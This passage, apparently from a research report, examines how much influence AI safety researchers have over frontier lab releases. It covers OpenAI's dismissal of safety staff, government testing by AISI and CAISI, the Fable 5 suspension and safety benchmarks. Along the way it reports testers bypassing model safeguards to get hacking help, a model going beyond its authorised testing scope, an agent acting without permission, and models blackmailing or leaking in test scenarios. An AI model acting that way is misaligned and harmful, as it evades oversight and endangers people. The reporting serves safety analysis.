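The evidence about Meta comes from a child-safety lawsuit brought by New Mexico. According to a filing made public in January 2026, child-safety staff objected in early 2024 to chatbots that could play minors in romantic roles, and staff messages said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had rejected parental controls. Meta replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively and that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. In January 2026 Meta also suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. The lawsuit seems to have achieved more than the staff's objections had, as regulators did at xAI after its safety teams had warned about Grok's image tools without success.

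These disputes are older than frontier AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common pattern at technology companies, in which executives back a safety team for a while, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and eventually dissolve it in a reorganisation. Its examples include the whistleblower Frances Haugen at Meta and Google's firing of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, though Gebru's dispute was about publishing a research paper, not stopping a release.

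No comparable case at Anthropic is public. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, told Mills after resigning in September that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." In these statements, neither man named a release that someone had tried to stop. The lack of public cases may be because Anthropic's managers listen to objections more often than managers elsewhere, or because its staff are more reluctant to describe the times they were overruled.

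### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety team, in the autumn of 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which investigated it from outside. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1.

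OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

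The three answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give a different explanation for each case:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and he says he tried to follow the company's policies as they then stood.
- Wang says the reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had been using for recruiting with permission. She had asked the IT department to remove the access, but it hadn't done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
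- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.

All three deny leaking information to a news site that reported on September 1 that Astra's design raised security concerns. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

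Both accounts concern the handling of information, so they are easier to reconcile than the public argument suggests. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was writing its internal policies during the investigation. Someone could therefore have broken a rule as OpenAI understood it by doing what colleagues had considered normal a month earlier. To judge the dismissals, outsiders would need to see the rules, the dates they took effect, and how OpenAI treated others who did similar things. OpenAI hasn't published any of this.

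In an earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in 2024 after he sent the board a memo about weak security. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, relays his account that the company formally warned him for sharing the memo and later told him the memo was why he was being fired instead of warned again. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. Two such cases could mean that OpenAI punishes safety researchers who speak up, or that safety researchers break information rules more often because their work involves more contact with outside experts.

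Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that didn't happen. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their other fear, that former colleagues would stop raising concerns, is much harder to check but may matter more, since an outside assessor depends partly on employees who are willing to talk.

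In the letter, the three also disagree with the whole industry's technical direction. They want labs to stop any development that makes models harder to monitor for as long as safety depends on monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares the worry and has said that the ability to read models' reasoning is "trending in a negative direction". OpenAI still released Astra, even though it was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Korbak had investigated the cause of the decline in monitorability. The three don't say that they tried to stop the release, but OpenAI's framework would have made that difficult because it has thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking but none for how far monitoring may deteriorate.

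### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team around the same time and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reported that he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches.

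Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, which the company calls iterative deployment. He argued that this had worked for weaker models but that advanced ones need the kind of protection found in nuclear power and aviation. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson meant several layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Robinson wrote that his former colleagues were smart and hard-working, but that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next".

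OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. But both of its training pauses that year followed accidents, so they were examples of the trial and error that Robinson was criticising.

In a better example that week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin reported. This time the company acted before any public harm, as Robinson says it should. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November.

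According to these reports, Robinson doesn't seem to have resigned over one particular launch, so his essay is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders overruled him on a specific decision. It is better evidence about the value of safety documents, since Robinson oversaw 12 of them and thought the company was still taking too little care.

### Who can stop a release?

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release but can't forbid one. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can approve a release the group opposes. The board of directors can reverse that decision.

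Peters reported in 2024, in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a launch over safety concerns. Its members were also OpenAI directors, so it was independent of the company's managers but not of its board. Since then, the attorneys general of California and Delaware have required directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained before letting OpenAI restructure. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever used its power to delay a launch, including when Astra was delayed.

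People inside OpenAI also decide whether its strictest rules, those for the Critical threshold, apply. After the Hugging Face breach, outside safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed its own limits. The company gave no model the Critical rating until Astra. The experts may have been wrong about the earlier models, but they could not force a review.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models the company has released, but only sometimes covers those used solely inside the company. The reviews OpenAI added in the autumn partly fill this gap.

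Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together, and required them to inform the board. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, has been the Responsible Scaling Officer since 2024. He probably has more influence than an ordinary safety manager would, but he also shares responsibility for building the models. Meta's Chief AI Officer similarly approves releases and runs the division that builds the models. Google DeepMind and xAI don't name a decision-maker in their frameworks.

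None of the five labs has said publicly that a safety researcher with no responsibility for the product can stop a release. A researcher who objects can stop one only by persuading an executive who wants the model to come out.

### What the successful cases had in common

The table compares the six failures with three decisions at OpenAI in 2026 that safety evidence did change. "Evidence" means a measurement or event that clearly counted against going ahead.

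| Decision | Written rule | Evidence | Recent serious incident | Known rival deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Changed** | | | | |
| Astra delayed, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training paused, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Astra version shelved, autumn 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| **Not changed** | | | | |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Yes | No | No | No |
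| Bard, 2023 | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Meta's romantic chatbots, 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Grok's image editing, 2025 | No | Partly | No | No |

Safety staff changed the decision in every case where there had been a recent serious incident, and in none where there hadn't. Whether they had evidence predicts the outcome almost as well. A written rule is a less reliable predictor, because two of the failures had one. Microsoft ignored its rule in India, and the hurried tests of GPT-4o found nothing that would have triggered the rule there. A rival's deadline clearly mattered for Bard and GPT-4o, but companies also made bad decisions without one.

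This pattern is weaker than it looks. The three successes all came from one company within about two months, after the same breach, so they are closer to one observation than three. They are also more recent than all the failures, and labs may have become more careful as their models became more dangerous, whatever evidence their safety staff brought. Most of the failures also involved ordinary harms, such as flattery or false answers, while the Astra delay concerned an ability to attack well-protected computer systems. Executives may take that kind of danger more seriously even when the evidence is equally good.

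The most useful comparison is probably between the April 2025 update and the shelved version of Astra. In both cases OpenAI had a model that was almost ready to ship and people who doubted it. OpenAI released the April update when the available measurements favoured release, but shelved the Astra version when a safety test supported the doubts. If the test made the difference, safety researchers can increase their influence by building tests before anyone needs them, even without new formal power. But the breach happened between the two decisions, and it may have changed how OpenAI reads its test results.

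### More authority at banks

These cases can't show whether giving safety staff more authority would help, because none of the staff had the authority to stop a release. Banks vary more in how much power they give their risk managers. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) studied this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, using data from 1995 to 2010 on about 70 of the largest publicly traded American bank holding companies.

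The index combined several facts from company filings. Some covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best-paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Others covered the board's risk committee, such as how often it met and whether its independent members had banking experience. The pay ratio is a sensible clue to the risk officer's authority, since a bank that pays its risk officer a tenth of what it pays its chief executive probably doesn't treat the two as equals.

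Ellul and Yerramilli then looked at tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares during the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. Banks with a high index before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and performed better during the crisis.

This is a better comparison than anything available for AI labs. The economists accounted for differences such as size, and they compared banks with their own record in other years, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as a cautious founder, but not of things that change over time. A board that becomes more cautious might both promote its risk officer and cut back on risky lending, and the cutback would then look like a result of the promotion.

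This may be a problem, since Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no benefit when the law forced banks to strengthen risk oversight. The two results can both be right, because a law that makes a bank appoint a risk officer can't easily make the chief executive listen to them. Authority may reduce risk only where the company grants it willingly, or it may just be a sign that the company was already careful.

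The finding is a reason to measure the authority of safety researchers at AI labs as well as their number. A similar index could record whether the head of safety is a senior executive, reports directly to the board and earns about as much as the head of research. Testing whether the index predicts safer behaviour would be much harder than it was for banks, because a bank's losses show up in its share price every day, while the disasters that worry safety researchers most haven't happened. Bank risk officers also have decades of data on loans that went bad. There are also far too few frontier labs to repeat the statistical analysis.

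### Objections that nobody hears about

The nine decisions in the table are public because someone resigned, sued, talked to a journalist or published a report. Most objections inside a lab probably end with a short delay, an extra filter or a polite refusal, and outsiders never learn of them.

Publicly known cases can badly mislead. If two hypothetical labs have each had 100 disputes over safety, the public might know of three successes and six failures at each, but not how the other 91 disputes ended.

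| | Lab C | Lab D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety staff succeeded | 60 | 10 |
| Share of successes made public | 1 in 20 | 3 in 10 |
| Safety staff failed | 40 | 90 |
| Share of failures made public | 3 in 20 | 1 in 15 |
| Public successes | 3 | 3 |
| Public failures | 6 | 6 |

Safety staff win 60% of disputes at Lab C and 10% at Lab D, but the two labs' public records of these disputes are identical. At Lab C, staff speak publicly about the disputes they lose, and managers don't bother to announce small delays. Lab D advertises its few delays as proof of responsibility, and its staff keep quiet about the disputes they lose.

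Labs have had reasons both to publicize safety decisions and to keep safety concerns private. OpenAI announced its 2026 pauses itself, which helped its reputation. But in 2024, current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, reprinted by VentureBeat, asking for "a right to warn" the public about the dangers of AI. They said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. That summer, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Sam Altman how OpenAI protected whistleblowers, citing a discrepancy between his public comments and reports of the company's actions. Staff who lose an argument may also stay silent to keep their influence inside the lab and have a chance of winning the next one.

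A lab could fix much of this by recording every formal safety objection, the evidence for it, who made the decision and what happened, and by letting an outsider publish the totals. OpenAI's procedures for its embedded assessors already provide for discussions with employees. If the assessors asked about past objections, they could count the unpublicized ones that changed a decision as well as those that didn't.

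## Are labs safer in countries with many safety researchers?

Labs in the United States, which probably has more safety researchers than any other country, score higher on safety on average than labs in China or France. But the gap between the best and worst American labs is twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages, so a lab's country is a poor guide to how safe it is. British government researchers have found flaws that American labs then tried to fix. But government researchers seem to have had little influence on the most drastic official action so far, the American order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

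### Where the researchers work

There is no census of safety researchers by country, only partial counts for the main centres.

| Centre | Main employers | Available counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Anthropic, OpenAI, the training programme MATS | 55 technical safety staff at the two labs; 48 papers led by MATS |
| London | Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind; about 100 employees at the institute |
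| Montreal | Mila, a university research institute | 46 papers |
| Beijing | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Z.ai | 10 or more safety staff at Z.ai |
| Shanghai | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 21 people named on one risk report |

The figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the 2025 survey of the field. The papers are those accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences between 2019 and mid-2026. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the number of employees at AISI, including managers. Adding these numbers together makes no sense. The paper counts are also too favourable to Mila and MATS, because the method was more likely to credit a non-profit than a company with leading a paper. Google DeepMind's figure includes safety researchers in California as well as London.

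The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) shows a different distribution. It lists 33 writers besides the chair, including 11 at American institutions and 11 at British ones. Canada, France and Germany have two each, and China has one. Britain is probably overrepresented, because the report grew out of a British summit and AISI provides half of its secretariat. Even so, Britain clearly has a large safety community for a country with only one frontier lab, which an American company owns.

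### Scores by country

The next table groups the labs in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index by country.

| Country | Labs | Average score | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI | 1.73 | 0.65 to 2.66 |
| Britain (American-owned) | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | One lab |
| China | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | 0.74 | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| France | Mistral | 0.33 | One lab |
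| Canada | None | None | None |

The American labs' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread of 2.01 points. That is about twice the 0.99-point gap between the American average (1.73) and the Chinese average (0.74). xAI, an American lab, scored below two of the three Chinese labs.

The gap between the averages could be luck. There are 35 ways to choose three of these seven labs, and in three of them, including the actual one, the chosen labs average 0.74 or less. So if country made no difference, an American lead at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time.

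Google DeepMind is hard to assign to a country. If it counts as American, the American average rises to 1.78 and the lead over China rises to 1.04, which is still only about half the spread among American labs. If it counts as British, Britain has the highest average in the table, but that average comes from a single lab, which scored lower than two labs in San Francisco.

The American lead also disappears in current harms, the domain most concerned with results. Converted to points, the American labs' letter grades average 1.35 and the Chinese labs' average 1.37, which is too close to distinguish. xAI's F pulls the American average down. The gap is widest in risk assessment, where the American labs average 1.65 and all three Chinese labs got an F.

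The typical American lab tests more for dangerous abilities and documents more of what it does than the typical Chinese lab, but its record on current harms is no better. A large national community of safety researchers could explain the extra testing, because it gives labs more people who know how to test. California's law and the American labs' greater wealth could also explain it.

### Canada, France and xAI

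Canada has one of the world's largest groups of safety researchers but no lab in the index, so we can't use it to test whether such a group makes local labs safer. Its researchers work on other countries' labs. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report from Montreal, and Mila provides half of the secretariat. Two of the seven experts who graded the labs for the Future of Life Institute are members of Mila, and one of them, David Krueger, was also a founding research director at AISI. Any safety benefit to frontier labs from Canadian researchers would appear in the scores of American or British companies.

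Mistral came last although the European Union leads in AI safety regulation, a mismatch that the Future of Life Institute calls "European dissonance". France has safety expertise, including a government institute similar to AISI and a researcher at Inria, the French national computing institute, who was one of the two lead writers of Bengio's report. But the reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismissed them. Researchers elsewhere in Paris can't run Mistral's tests or write its policies unless the company wants them to.

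xAI is the clearest counterexample within a single country. It has the same federal government as Anthropic and OpenAI, can recruit from the same pool of safety researchers, and is rich enough to pay them. Its score is 2.01 points lower than Anthropic's. A shortage of researchers can't be the reason, because xAI had hired safety staff and then lost them as it loosened its rules on sexual images. Its leadership is a more likely explanation.

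### Chinese research and Chinese labs

Chinese safety researchers study many of the same dangers as Western ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) describes tests at the Shanghai AI Laboratory for hacking, manipulation, deception, AI research that escapes human control, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines. An earlier edition also covered biological and chemical weapons and collusion between agents. In one new experiment, models trained on data of which only 1–5% was flawed became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. The team also developed remedies, including a training method that made models up to 62% less likely to change their opinions when another model tried to manipulate them.

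The laboratory tested 13 models, eight of them Chinese, including two from Alibaba and one from Z.ai. The text introducing the models mentions DeepSeek and Mistral, but neither company has a model on the list. The team chose from models available by the end of January 2026, so most of its findings came too late to affect those releases but could still help the companies with their next ones.

Liu and colleagues build on a framework for managing frontier risks, so Chinese labs had a domestic model for their own policies, but the three in the index hadn't used it to publish one by June 2026. Z.ai is in Beijing, the same city as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The founding dean of that institute, Yi Zeng, sat on the panel that gave Z.ai a D- and DeepSeek an F. (His own grades may have been kinder.)

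The Chinese government influences these companies more reliably than safety researchers do. Since August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese laws, standards and guidance so that they wouldn't judge Chinese labs only by Western habits of voluntary disclosure. It concluded that the ratings of all three companies largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. One reviewer saw "complete passivity" in the companies' reliance on government guidance about very advanced AI.

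Regulation doesn't make the three labs equally safe. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- for current harms, and DeepSeek got a D-. Reviewers credited Z.ai with building some safety research into its products and with guarding against threats from its own internal use of AI. They thought Alibaba responded properly after one of its agents acted without permission. They found little similar to praise at DeepSeek. The grades match what the companies disclose about their staff, since Z.ai and Alibaba have safety teams and DeepSeek has described none. However, the disclosure itself may have helped Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades.

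Foreign governments test Chinese models too. Because Z.ai and DeepSeek release their models' weights, anyone with enough computing power can run them. The AI Security Institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Other countries can learn from such tests what capabilities to expect, but neither company needs to cooperate with the tests or respond to the results.

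### What a government institute can do

A safety researcher in a lab usually works on one company's models. A government institute can run the same tests on rival companies' models, publish findings that a company would prefer to withhold, and pass secret findings to intelligence agencies.

AISI is the best example. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google, and it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to the New York Times. In spring 2026 its testers took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. They report such findings to the companies, which try to fix the flaws. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations in April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its results six days after Anthropic announced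 the model.

AISI's researchers also influence policy. In *Reflections on AISI*, a departing research director wrote that the institute's research turns "unusually directly" into policy and action, though the essay encouraged people to apply for jobs there. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

Britain's AISI is some evidence that a national community of safety researchers makes labs safer. Labs have strengthened their safeguards because of its safety researchers' work. But Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created it after a 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so he and the lab leaders deserve much of the credit. Two of those labs are in San Francisco, and British researchers have made American models safer. In a comparison of countries, that would count as an American success.

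AISI can do this only while the companies let it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. It also gets no information about how the best models are trained, which a lab's own researchers often have. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give AISI its newest model to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. A lab's managers can shut a foreign institute out completely, which goes further than their power to overrule the lab's own safety team.

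The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants only to help the industry write technical standards, not to impose requirements on developers. Government safety researchers evidently make some of the same mistakes as the labs. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the institute had authorised. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

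The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million and says AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. CAISI has some of the best technical experts in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's language models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Labs often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none so that it can test what the models can do.

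In the same announcement, CAISI said that xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had agreed to new testing arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, so five labs now give the government early access to their models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. For xAI, which has almost no safety researchers of its own, this is one benefit of being in a country with many. Government experts can test its models for national security threats, although they can't make xAI act on what they find.

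CAISI's findings are also less publicly visible than AISI's. Transformer noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may report more of its findings privately, especially if they are classified. But the White House has also weakened CAISI. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's head. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

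### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

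According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trigger was a discovery by Amazon researchers that they could get around Fable's safeguards with prompts that made it identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Dozens of security practitioners also considered the controls misguided, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

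Officials were unhappy with Anthropic's response as well as with the flaw. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied this and said that officials had first asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, without giving details. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials were also concerned that China might get access to the model and copy it, a motive that had little to do with the Amazon discovery.

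Accounts differ on whether the government's own safety researchers shaped the order. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks". When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. Transformer reported that CAISI was only "peripherally involved". In its account, CAISI apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, but the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials, advisers and business leaders.

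Transformer's account is more convincing. Kessler was defending the order before Congress and didn't say that CAISI had recommended it. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but if its summary is fair, CAISI's tests probably weren't the reason the model was taken offline.

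Other researchers did matter. The Amazon team provided the evidence that alarmed the White House, although Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had also been in contact with the administration, and his warning probably got more attention than a researcher's would have. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that AISI, American government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The order rested on a narrower flaw that Anthropic considered minor.

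Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic's other concessions may matter more for safety. It promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and computing power for their research. Government safety researchers thus gained better access, although they had done little to bring it about.

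The government can remove a model from the market within hours, and no safety team inside a lab has shown comparable power. The government used this power on the lab with the highest score in the index, through a private letter and without publishing a standard that other labs could follow. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the resulting rules as "ad hoc". OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers at the government's request, and CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision too, according to Transformer.

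A standard test could give government researchers a more regular role. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system in which labs can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. On August 3, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration had settled the details of tests for hacking ability. Transformer had earlier heard that CAISI would play a "crucial" part. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Kessler told Congress that labs that don't cooperate now know the department has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

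## Can safety researchers make frontier development more dangerous?

They can, and they probably have. Safety researchers developed a training method that helped turn language models into products, and worries about AI led people to found labs that now compete to build the most capable models. How much harm this did depends on what would have happened anyway. There is less evidence that having a respected safety team leads regulators to go easier on a lab, or that pay and loyalty keep safety researchers quiet.

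### Training from human feedback

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. If someone asks it a question, it may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the model more useful. People compare several of its answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to predict how highly people would rate any answer, and developers then train the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings.

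RLHF began as safety research. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 as a simple version of a broader plan, in which humans judge an AI system's actions and train it to act in ways they approve of. Colleagues adapted it to language models, and OpenAI later used it in products including ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

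Christiano, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), defended the work. He argued that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that more ambitious alignment methods use the same ingredients. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well commercially, and that companies would have adopted RLHF without him. Holding it back might also have made later progress more abrupt, because people would have underestimated AI for longer. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. (0.3% of four years is about four days.)

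Oliver Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which would make the increase 2–5%. Christiano accepted that range and estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer. Habryka expected a larger effect because more of the extra money would go directly towards general AI.

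They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to its easy interface and to the public's surprise at how good language models had become. One commenter countered with the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users in February 2023. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the alternatives to RLHF might not have been good enough to sell, though this argument relies on a guess about one rushed product.

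If others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argues, he also deserves less credit for its benefits. If he brought it forward by a year, he brought forward both the safety research that depends on it and the profits. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, as an example of research that would not have been possible without RLHF. Such research could justify a few weeks of acceleration. But all these estimates are guesses, and Christiano and Anthropic were judging work in which they had a stake.

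### When safety scores measure ability

Safety research can also fail to make models safer than they would have become anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They used principal component analysis to combine each of 26 chat models' results on 12 ability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score. This method weights the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the resulting score accounted for about 71% of it. They then correlated the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

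| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
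| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general ability. For comparison, the average correlation between two ability tests was about 0.68. A lab could raise its scores on these safety benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. The negative correlations are more worrying, because more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

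This correlation across models is evidence that some safety research is redundant, but it isn't evidence that the research speeds up AI, because it doesn't show what safety researchers did to any of the models. But Ren and colleagues also argue that people often label a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it, even when it resembles ordinary capabilities work. If so, counts of a lab's safety publications may include work that makes its models more capable.

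Later studies make the benchmarks look less reliable, but don't show that they all measure ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One asks a model to judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models tested. Models' headline scores on that benchmark had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a general-knowledge test, but the share of harmless records they recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with those scores.

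*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays below a limit. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that a project could pass or fail depending on the benchmark's scoring method.

Greater ability doesn't reliably make agents safer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models with more general knowledge completed more retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes early evidence of a similar pattern in several other benchmarks. But work aimed specifically at safety can help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, found that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general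 improvements in ability would predict.

Successful alignment could create another danger, because a model that reliably does what its operator wants is more useful to a malicious operator. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats whether alignment work increases misuse as an open empirical question, and recommends that technical papers assess the risk. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods, but it opposes stopping alignment research because poorly aligned models also harm people.

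### Labs founded by worried people

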